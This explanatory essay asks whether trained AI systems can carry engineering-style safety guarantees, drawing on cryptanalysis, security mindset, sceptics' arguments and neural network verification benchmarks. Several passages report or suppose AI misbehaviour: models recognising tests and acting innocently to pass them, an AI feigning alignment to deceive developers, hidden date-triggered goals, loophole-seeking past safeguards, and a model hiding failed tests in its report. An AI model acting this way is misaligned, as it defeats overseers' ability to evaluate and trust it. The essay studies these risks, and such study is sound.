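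Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Mythos found a way to do so for HAWK's lattice, which they had left as an open question. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would remove many of HAWK's advantages. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, before making it public.

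HAWK's designers chose its lattice but evidently didn't know everything that follows from it. In this respect, designed systems are more like trained ones than the word "designed" suggests.

Neither scheme was in use as a standard, so the review process worked. But SIKE and HAWK show that surviving for years can be weak evidence of security, especially if few people have tried hard to break the scheme. Mythos at first made little effort to attack AES, and reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. It found the improved attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. A cipher's reputation may discourage human experts in the same way.

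Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has also worked on hiding backdoors in neural networks, argues that confidence must rest on withstanding rigorous scrutiny, "not on the absence of attacks" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Outsiders need to know about failed attacks as well as successful ones to judge that scrutiny. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose cryptographers assess new findings, has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

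### Weaknesses in ciphers already in use

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) makes that request. The group wrote it after a research version of Claude found a new quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. As the size n of the lattice's building blocks grows, the number of operations the attack needs grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards fix n at 256 and add more blocks for more security. At that size the new attack is much worse than the old ones and would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Researchers have separately used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to develop non-quantum attacks on similar lattices.

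*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. CIRG still recommends adopting them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

A more serious discovery became public in the first week of December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, while testing its unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptography now used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there all along. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but withheld the details.

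The US government has not said which systems are affected either. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him about a break of P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, but this was unconfirmed as of 4 December (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). If the report is right, cryptographers missed something important despite studying elliptic curve schemes publicly since 1985.

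The US National Security Agency responded by urging a faster move to post-quantum schemes. This surprised Schneier, because those schemes are relatively new (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). One way to deal with their newness is to combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both, which CIRG encourages. The second scheme helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of the first, so the group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

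### Yudkowsky and the security mindset

Yudkowsky has long used security engineering as a model for alignment. A bridge engineer can often ignore a failure that would occur once in a trillion years, but an attacker may be able to cause an equally improbable failure on purpose.

Suppose a bug makes a login program accept one particular string of 20 letters as well as the right password. A tester who tries a billion random strings will almost certainly miss it and report no errors. Somebody who reads the code can find the string and get in every time. The tester's result is a fair estimate of how often random strings get through, but attackers don't pick strings at random.

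Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* contrasts two responses to this. People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block each one, for instance by putting extra protection around the file that holds users' passwords. People with a security mindset try to make the system depend on fewer assumptions. They would store only a scrambled version of each password, which is very hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the file does not automatically get the passwords.

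Yudkowsky applies this to AI because a capable system may search a huge number of plans for one that achieves its goal. If its safety rules have a loophole, the search could find it, even if a plan picked at random would almost never use it. Testers who patch each loophole they find will miss the ones they didn't think of. He therefore wants developers to aim to build an AI that doesn't look for ways around its safeguards.

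The alignment researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that security is hard because intelligent attackers look for flaws, and that alignment methods don't usually face such an attacker. An AI would already have to be badly misaligned to act as one. This is a good reason not to treat every model as an enemy. But human attackers do write prompts to get around a model's restrictions, and an optimiser can exploit a mistake in its objective without hostile intent. Random tests can be very misleading in both cases.

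### How far the comparison holds

Cryptographers know what counts as a break. Anyone can check the attack on HAWK by generating a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Even for the attack on seven-round AES, which nobody can run, the claim is precise, and two Anthropic researchers became confident in it after nearly a month of work. People can disagree, however, about whether a chatbot's answer is a failure of alignment. A narrower requirement, such as never revealing a certain password, is much easier to attack in a useful way, but a model could meet many such requirements and still not do what its users intend.

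Cryptographers have also been attacking the same AES since NIST adopted it, so evidence about its security accumulates. AI companies often replace a model within months, and what attackers learned about the old one may not apply to the new one. AES computes the same function in a laboratory as in a bank, and researchers can study it under the conditions a real attacker would face, whereas a language model may behave differently in situations no tester thought to create.

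NIST could leave HAWK open to public attack for two years because nobody needed to use it yet. A developer could do something similar by freezing a model and publishing its weights long before deploying it. That would be expensive in a competitive industry, and it would also give the weights to people who want to misuse the model.

Confidence in AES comes partly from public attempts to break it and partly from a proof, which would be harder to reproduce for a trained AI system. Daemen and Rijmen could prove their bound in a few steps because they had chosen the S-box and the mixing step with such a proof in mind. Ordinary training selects weights for their score on the objective, regardless of whether they make the system's properties easy to prove.

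## Why might training rule out an engineer's guarantee?

Several sceptics argue that a trained system cannot carry the kind of guarantee that engineers give. Their arguments differ, but most of them draw on these premises:

1. An engineer's guarantee rests on knowing why a system's parts produce its behaviour.
2. Training selects for behaviour on the training data, not for any known mechanism.
3. Many mechanisms behave alike on that data and differently elsewhere.
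4. Tests cover only the situations that testers sample.

If all of this is true, nobody can say in advance what a trained system will do in new conditions. Bridge designers were sometimes in a similar position, and learned from the bridges that fell. Some sceptics therefore add another premise:

5. The first serious failure of a very powerful AI system may be one that nobody can correct.

### Medicines and bred animals

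Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a guarantee requires a known mechanism. He says that ten successful tests are weak evidence about the thousands of cases that come up in use. Their main value is to support a theory of the device, which engineers then rely on for the other cases. A steam locomotive is complicated, but its builders don't have to work out how it would behave off its rails because it almost never leaves them.

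Medicine shows that a guarantee doesn't always require knowing how something works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists only worked out how it relieves pain in the 1970s. A modern clinical trial can bound how often such a drug causes a given side effect. That bound is a guarantee as long as later patients resemble the ones in the trial, which they don't always. In the late 1950s doctors gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, although its makers had not properly tested it in pregnancy, and about 10,000 babies had severe birth defects.

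Trials of AI models have the further problem that a model, unlike a drug, may act differently when it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that models could recognise a test and behave innocently to pass it, according to *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Even drug trials, which don't have this problem, miss a lot that biochemistry can reveal, as Goodfire's Eric Ho points out in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

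Animal breeding is closer to training, because breeders also select for behaviour. People had reliable sheepdogs long before anyone knew about neurons. But a breeder starts with a familiar animal, and each litter differs only a little from its parents. A developer training a much larger model can't count on it being so similar to earlier ones. The developer does have finer control, though, because they can choose every training example, while a breeder mostly chooses which animals mate.

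Soares doubts that selection reliably produces the goal it selects for. His *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* notes that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up liking ice cream, and only when it is frozen. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope prefers to compare training to raising children, which parents do without a security engineer's suspicion. But unlike AI systems, children inherit brains very similar to their parents'.

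These examples show that a guarantee can rest on either a known mechanism or a long record gathered in conditions like those of future use. A new AI model doesn't have such a record.

### Inspecting and retraining

Ordinary training largely selects for behaviour alone, but developers don't have to accept the first network they get. They can copy it, run it a thousand times on slightly different prompts, change its activations and train it again.

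People are "black boxes" too, writes Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He cites experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for their actions afterwards. He takes this as evidence that every sufficiently complex intelligence is partly unexplainable. It also shows that society already relies on minds, including those of employees, that are harder to inspect than a neural network.

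Retraining can remove some of the ambiguity that training leaves. In the earlier two-weight example, any weights that added up to 2 fitted the data, and one run of training produced a network that outputs 2.5 for the inputs 1 and 0. Suppose the developer wants 1 in that case, and adds it as a second example. The weights now have to satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 1

Only (1, 1) does, and gradient descent with a small enough step size will reach it from any starting point.

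This repair worked because the developer knew which example to add. With a large model, developers may discover the missing example only after something goes wrong. Yudkowsky adds in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that a problem developers patch in a weaker system may return in a more capable one.

### Can anyone verify a learned goal?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that nobody can ever verify what goal a model has learned. Arvan compares two rules. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. A model following either rule would have behaved the same way before that date. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date, and there are endless rules of this kind. Arvan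 concludes that safety tests and interpretability can at best create an illusion of alignment.

Suppose a network receives ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If it answers 1,000 of them correctly in tests, its answers to the other 24 are still unknown. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, rules that fit the tests, and only one of them is right on every input.

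Networks do far better than chance on inputs they have not seen, so training must strongly favour some rules over others. If training were equally likely to produce each of the 17 million rules, networks would do no better than chance on those inputs, and the network would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Because training favours some rules, the number of possible rules doesn't show whether the network is wrong. Training may favour bad rules, and Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise, discussed some baffling cases with 80,000 Hours. Researchers have to study training to find out which rules it favours.

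Developers can also examine a network's weights, not just its past behaviour. For the network with a single weight, w = 2, the rule "double the input until 2030, then triple it" fits every output so far but not the weight. The network has no clock and its weight is fixed, so it will double its input whenever anyone runs it.

A large language model may find the date in its prompt, so it could follow a rule that changes with the date, and nobody can yet rule this out by reading its billions of weights. This is a problem of scale, although Arvan presents it as one of logic. His own proposal, to control AI as societies control people, with police, military and social incentives, faces the same difficulty, because a model that has responded to deterrence so far might have learned to do so only until 2030.

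### What a passed test is worth

Worden imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table. Nobody knows where the table came from. The program passes 120 tests, and Worden argues that this shows only that it works in those 120 cases.

That is too pessimistic if the testers drew the cases at random from those that users will enter. By the calculation for random tests given earlier, 120 successes support 95% confidence that the program fails less than about once in 40 uses. They are much weaker evidence that it never fails. Suppose the only alternative to a perfect table is one that is right 99% of the time. The faulty table would pass all 120 tests with probability

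0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

Someone who first thought a perfect table was as likely as a faulty one should now be about 77% confident that the table is perfect. Someone who first gave it one chance in a million should now give it about three in a million. Worden likewise argues, without numbers, that a good theory of the device justifies starting with more confidence, and that people have no such theory for a large network.

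His example also suggests a way to get a guarantee without knowing the table's history. A table covering the numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and a computer can check that each row starts at 0 and that each step along a row adds the row's own number. If both are true, the whole table is right.

A multiplication table for every pair of 32-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ entries, and checking a billion a second would take more than 580 years. An engineer who knows how a multiplication program works can instead write a short proof that it is correct for every pair. A proof exists in both cases, but knowing how the program works makes its proof short enough to use.

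### Will large networks always be opaque?

Worden thinks that nobody, including future engineers and superintelligent AI, will ever have a usable theory of a large neural network. He argues that such a theory would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and that the only way to predict anything from it would be to run the network. But one enormous description doesn't rule out a shorter one. For example, a list of the position and speed of every molecule would fully describe the gas in a cylinder, but engineers use pressure and temperature instead.

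Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of an advanced AI will have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He gives the example of a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that affected the decision, while a complete explanation is a copy of the network.

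He supports this with a result about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This doesn't show that the decisions of a useful network are among the strings that can't be shortened.

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that if people could fully explain a language model, they could write the explanation as a set of readable rules. Those rules would be an expert system, the kind of program that researchers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew. Cheng concludes that no such explanation can exist, because expert systems are much weaker than language models.

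The argument generalizes from the rules that people managed to write to all the rules that anyone could write. Specialists could not put everything they knew into words, but researchers who study a network's internal parts don't depend on what specialists can articulate. Cheng also holds that language and mathematics cannot capture a system in which many variables continuously affect one another, but Newton described in a few equations how the planets all continuously pull on one another.

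A guarantee may not need a full explanation. Suppose a simpler mortgage program multiplies each of the hundred facts by a weight and adds up the results. To be sure that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's score, a regulator only needs to check that the weight on income is not negative. A network with many layers would need a longer argument, but still not an account of every decision.

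Sceptics can fairly answer that alignment is much broader than this. A property such as "never deceives its users" involves almost everything a language model does. Nanda no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely, but he still sees value in partial understanding. In his interview with Wiblin, he suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, alongside other methods. That might catch many problems, but Nanda (2025) acknowledges that interpretability has trouble proving that deception is absent. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more harshly that years of such research have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves.

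Soares thinks researchers could understand these systems better, but he expects that what they learn will help them build more capable AI before it helps them align it.

### When the first failure is the last

Yudkowsky illustrated the need for theory with a fictional dialogue about rockets, set in a world where people have aircraft but have not discovered Newton's laws. A researcher, Beth, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there. She studies an imaginary cannonball that circles a perfectly round, airless Earth. Her critic objects that real weather is too complicated for such mathematics, and that the pilot can steer. Beth replies that fins may stop working at great heights. She thinks the chance of reaching the Moon without her theorems is close to zero. She wants to raise that chance, but doesn't expect the theorems to provide certainty.

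In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that AI developers cannot rely on trial and error instead. They can experiment on weak systems, but they would get no second attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Some problems may also appear only in powerful systems, including a tendency to look aligned in order to deceive them. If this tendency appears after about half of the other problems, the rest will first arise in systems that may already be deceiving the developers.

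Soares compares this with choosing a dictator. You could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. A theory of how Bob thinks might help you predict that, but its first real test would come when he took power. Even very successful theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, with only small anomalies such as Mercury's orbit, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

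A commenter on Soares's essay offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample. They found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, made their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once they had a glider good enough to experiment with. Theory and practice advance together like this in most engineering, but the approach depends on being able to recover from failures, as the Wrights could when a glider crashed.

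The Moon landing is a better test of the sceptics' case, because the first attempt to land people there succeeded. NASA knew Newton's laws and had rehearsed most of the mission on earlier flights. AI developers can rehearse too, if failures in weaker systems are similar enough to those they need to prevent in stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important failures won't be similar enough. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems change as they become more capable, so neither side can settle the question by pointing to bridges or rockets.

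### None now, none by current methods, or none ever

People who say that AI cannot carry guarantees may mean that no large model now has an alignment guarantee, that current methods cannot produce one, or that no method ever will. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

There is good evidence that no large model has such a guarantee now, and some people who build the models agree. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour from a model's internal mechanisms, and so struggle to rule it out. He added that the same opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the risks are real.

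Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that current methods will not be enough. Yudkowsky does not require a proof of safety, and wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. MIRI's early research plan was to look for some of that missing theory. *MIRI's Approach* predicted that any highly reliable AI would need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency". The claim about current methods is partly a forecast that understanding will come too late, so the premises about training alone cannot establish it.

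The claim that no method will ever work needs much more support. Arvan makes it about learned goals, Worden about large networks taken by themselves, and Yampolskiy about complete explanations of some decisions. None of them shows that every useful proof about a large network must be too long to find or check, though Yampolskiy also appeals to theorems about the limits of computation. Worden allows that a larger system could be safe if its network were inside a controller that people understood and that could veto the network's actions. Cheng likewise recommends controls that limit what a model can do regardless of what is happening inside it.

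## What can be proved about a trained network today?

Programs called neural network verifiers can prove mathematically that a trained network meets a specification for every input in a stated region. This is a kind of formal verification, in which the proof is about a model of the system. Verifiers now handle some networks with millions of weights, so useful proofs about trained networks are possible, but the properties they prove are far narrower than alignment.

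### How a verifier works

A verification problem consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the network's output. For example, the region might be every picture that can be made by changing each pixel of a dog photograph by at most a small amount, and the condition might be that the network still labels the picture "dog". The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample. Testing can't provide such a proof, because even a tiny region contains far more pictures than anyone could test.

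Many networks are built from units that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Here is a network with two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives 0, so y = x. When x is above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 1.5. The network meets this requirement, but a verifier has to prove that it does.

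The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. The verifier goes through the network layer by layer and keeps only the lowest and highest value that each unit could have:

1. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
3. y is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. For y to reach 2, the first unit would have to give 2 while the second gave 0. Both units depend on the same x, so that can't happen, but the intervals don't reflect this shared dependence.

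The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and tracking each unit's output as a formula in x instead of a range. For x from 0 to 1, y = x, which is at most 1. For x from 1 to 2, y = x − (x − 1), and the x terms cancel to leave 1. The two cases give the true range of y, 0 to 1. Splitting alone is not enough, because plain intervals would still allow y to reach 2 in the second case.

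Each unit that a verifier splits can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. Verifiers therefore try to manage without splitting, by enclosing an uncertain unit between straight lines. For any α between 0 and 1, the line α(x − 1) never rises above ReLU(x − 1), so

y ≤ x − α(x − 1)

With α = 0, this shows only that y is at most 2, but with α = 1 it shows that y is at most 1, and no split is needed. The best verifiers search for good values of α, split a unit when the lines are still too loose, and drop each case as soon as they prove it. Researchers call this branch and bound. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

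The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's weights as well as the function they compute. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives the same output as the first network for every x from 0 to 2, but plain intervals are enough to find its exact range. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems that extend this idea to networks in general, but notes that constructing the easier network would probably take exponential work. Ordinary training doesn't favour the version that is easier to verify.

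### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for an unsolved problem, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. On one set of problems, the tool NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for a score of −3,270.

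The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool from a team led at the University of Illinois. It had also beaten six other tools to win the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Finding a counterexample is often much easier than proving that none exists. A deliberately simple entry, which looked for counterexamples and used straight-line bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but produced only 544 proofs.

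These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
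| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A high score means that a tool answered many questions, not that the networks were safe. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign properties, which each required a network to give the same answer when the pixels of a road sign changed slightly. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them.

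The verifiers can also be wrong. A verifier is sound if it never approves a network that breaks the specification, and complete if it never rejects one that meets it. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the tools don't have to supply checkable proofs, so a false claim of proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include problems whose answers the organisers already know, and the organisers eventually want to require checkable proofs. The need for such proofs is more pressing because the developers of the second-placed tool, vibecheck, had Claude Code write it over two months. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, but few people would want to rely on that record alone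 when verifying a network for an aircraft.

### Large networks and small regions

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 problems allow changes to anything from one pixel of a picture to all 150,528 input values. The winner proved all 18, vibecheck proved 16, and NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved 15 each. Such proofs are possible in so large a network probably because most ReLU units stay on or stay off when the change to the picture is small enough, which leaves the verifier few cases to split.

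Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify because they multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines enclose the products less tightly. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two and three layers because they were shrunk to make verification feasible. Each property requires the network to keep its answer when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties, which is a better result than it looks because the benchmark leaves out the easiest cases. But a language model with a trillion parameters would be more than ten million times as large as either network.

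A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, but it also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the cases with counterexamples. The figure of 123 is therefore safer to quote.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, much as the designers of AES did with their cipher. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks this way. One of them correctly classified 83.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set. For 66.0% of the pictures, the winning tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value would make the network wrong. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures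 correctly, so training for verification lowers accuracy considerably. The proofs also take a lot of computing. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

### Proofs and rounding errors

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the usual number format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A network does millions of such additions, and different chips and programs may do them in different orders. As a result, the same input may narrowly violate the specification on one computer and narrowly meet it on another.

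Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. The organisers point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could correctly prove the original property while another produced a counterexample to the looser version, and both would count as right.

In 2026 the organisers checked every proposed counterexample with one fixed version of standard software. The input had to lie exactly inside the stated region. If the output actually broke the specification, the counterexample overrode any reported proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found it still got its points, but the result didn't count against other tools. This makes the scoring consistent, but the reference software also rounds, so borderline cases still have no answer that holds on every machine.

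A proof about exact arithmetic is therefore not quite a proof about the program that runs. Engineers can prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Both methods make the proof harder to find.

### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. This was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It receives five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system gives the instruction with the lowest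 score.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues specified ten properties that these networks should have. One requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. This covers a whole class of encounters, unlike a property about one photograph. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

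The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample gives engineers an exact encounter to examine, though it doesn't necessarily mean that two aircraft would collide.

A proof covers only one response to one set of readings, so it does not show that the drone would avoid a collision. That also depends on how the drone moves and what the network recommends a second later. To prove something about the whole flight, a verifier needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the environment. The verifier bounds the network's output, uses the world model to bound where the aircraft could go next, and feeds those positions back into the network. Any looseness in the bounds can build up with each step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition on problems of this kind,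 in which four tools tackled 12 benchmarks.

VNN-COMP also included 80 problems about whether a network can keep a small drone stable, and the top two tools solved them all. To make the problems easier, the benchmark uses a second network trained to approximate how the drone moves. The proofs are about that approximation, and someone still has to show that a real drone behaves similarly.

### Rules for learned parts in aircraft

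A network like those in ACAS Xu fits poorly with DO-178C because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) identified current certification's dependence on engineers' explicit knowledge as a gap.

Their joint committee has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 by SAE. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting reports are due in June 2027, including one on gaps in how the standard handles reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

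European regulators are at a similar stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to more advanced automation, where a person may not be present.

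Formal verification could supply part of the evidence that such rules require. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed three networks to VNN-COMP. The networks estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 and disproving 17. Collins wants such checks to help show that a network has no unintended functions.

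### Attempts on language models

Most work on verifying language systems has dealt with classifiers, which sort sentences into categories, rather than with models that write text. The safeNLP benchmark is motivated partly by European rules that chatbots must disclose that they are not human. One of its two classifiers recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", and the other deals with medical queries. Its authors built each problem in four steps:

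1. Take a sentence and create variants with the same meaning, by changing letters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
2. Use a separate network, Sentence-BERT, to turn the variants into lists of numbers.
3. Find the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains all the variants.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because they are points in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the box, and someone may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. They also don't cover Sentence-BERT, or what the chatbot says once the classifier has recognised the question.

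*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, to the text a language model generates. PCTL is a logic for stating properties that involve probability, such as "the chance of an insult within the next five words is below 1%". A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word continuations of a single prompt, so a checker has to limit which ones it explores. Its results apply only to the chosen prompt and the continuations within that limit.

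Other researchers are trying to scale up bound propagation. Ladner and colleagues cite early work by the NeuralSAT team on bounds for large GPT models. Some researchers hope to shorten proofs by first working out how a network computes its answers.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Verifiers for image classifiers start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it only slightly. They don't prove that the network recognises dogs, because nobody has a formal definition of what a dog looks like. If the network calls a photograph of a dog a cat, a verifier could prove just as rigorously that it calls all the neighbouring pictures cats. A photograph of another dog will almost certainly lie outside every set of pictures that anyone has verified.

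This approach works less well for language. A tiny change to every pixel should not change what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. ACAS Xu is much easier to specify because an encounter is described by five numbers and has only five possible answers. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, and no simple formula identifies the ones in which a user asks for medical advice.

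A proof may also cover the wrong property. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied networks that read brain signals to work out which movement a person is imagining. The proof bounded how far a network's output could move when its input changed by up to a given amount, and the bound held for all nine people tested. But when Bindra deliberately altered the signals within that limit, one network's accuracy dropped by 25.7%. If two answers have scores of 6 and 5, a valid proof that no score can move by more than 20 doesn't show that the higher one will stay ahead. The remedy here is to prove that the right answer keeps the highest score.

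There is no such remedy for "the model does not deceive its user", which has no accepted formal statement. Defining it as "every statement in the output is true" would forbid fiction and honest mistakes, yet it would allow a model to report truthfully that 40 tests of a program had passed without mentioning that ten others had failed.

The developer might instead try to require that the model never lead the user to believe something the model represents as false. This is closer to what people mean by deception, but it refers to two things outside the network's inputs and outputs. One is what the model represents as true, which the developer would need a reliable way to read from its activations. The other is what the user will come to believe, which depends on what the user already knows, so the developer would need a mathematical model of that person. A faster verifier would not help with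 either, because it would still need a precise condition to check.

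## Do mathematical theorems rule out alignment guarantees?

Several papers use theorems about computation to argue that nobody can ever guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe. The theorems are correct, and the best known of them apply to hand-written programs as much as to neural networks. They rule out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible system, but not a proof about one particular system or about a family of systems chosen to make proofs easy. A result from cryptography, about networks from a dishonest trainer, is harder to avoid.

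### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written such a program and called it `halts`. Then anyone could write this:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary): run forever
    else: stop
```

`contrary` runs forever if `halts` classifies it as stopping, and stops if `halts` classifies it as running forever. The classification is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist.

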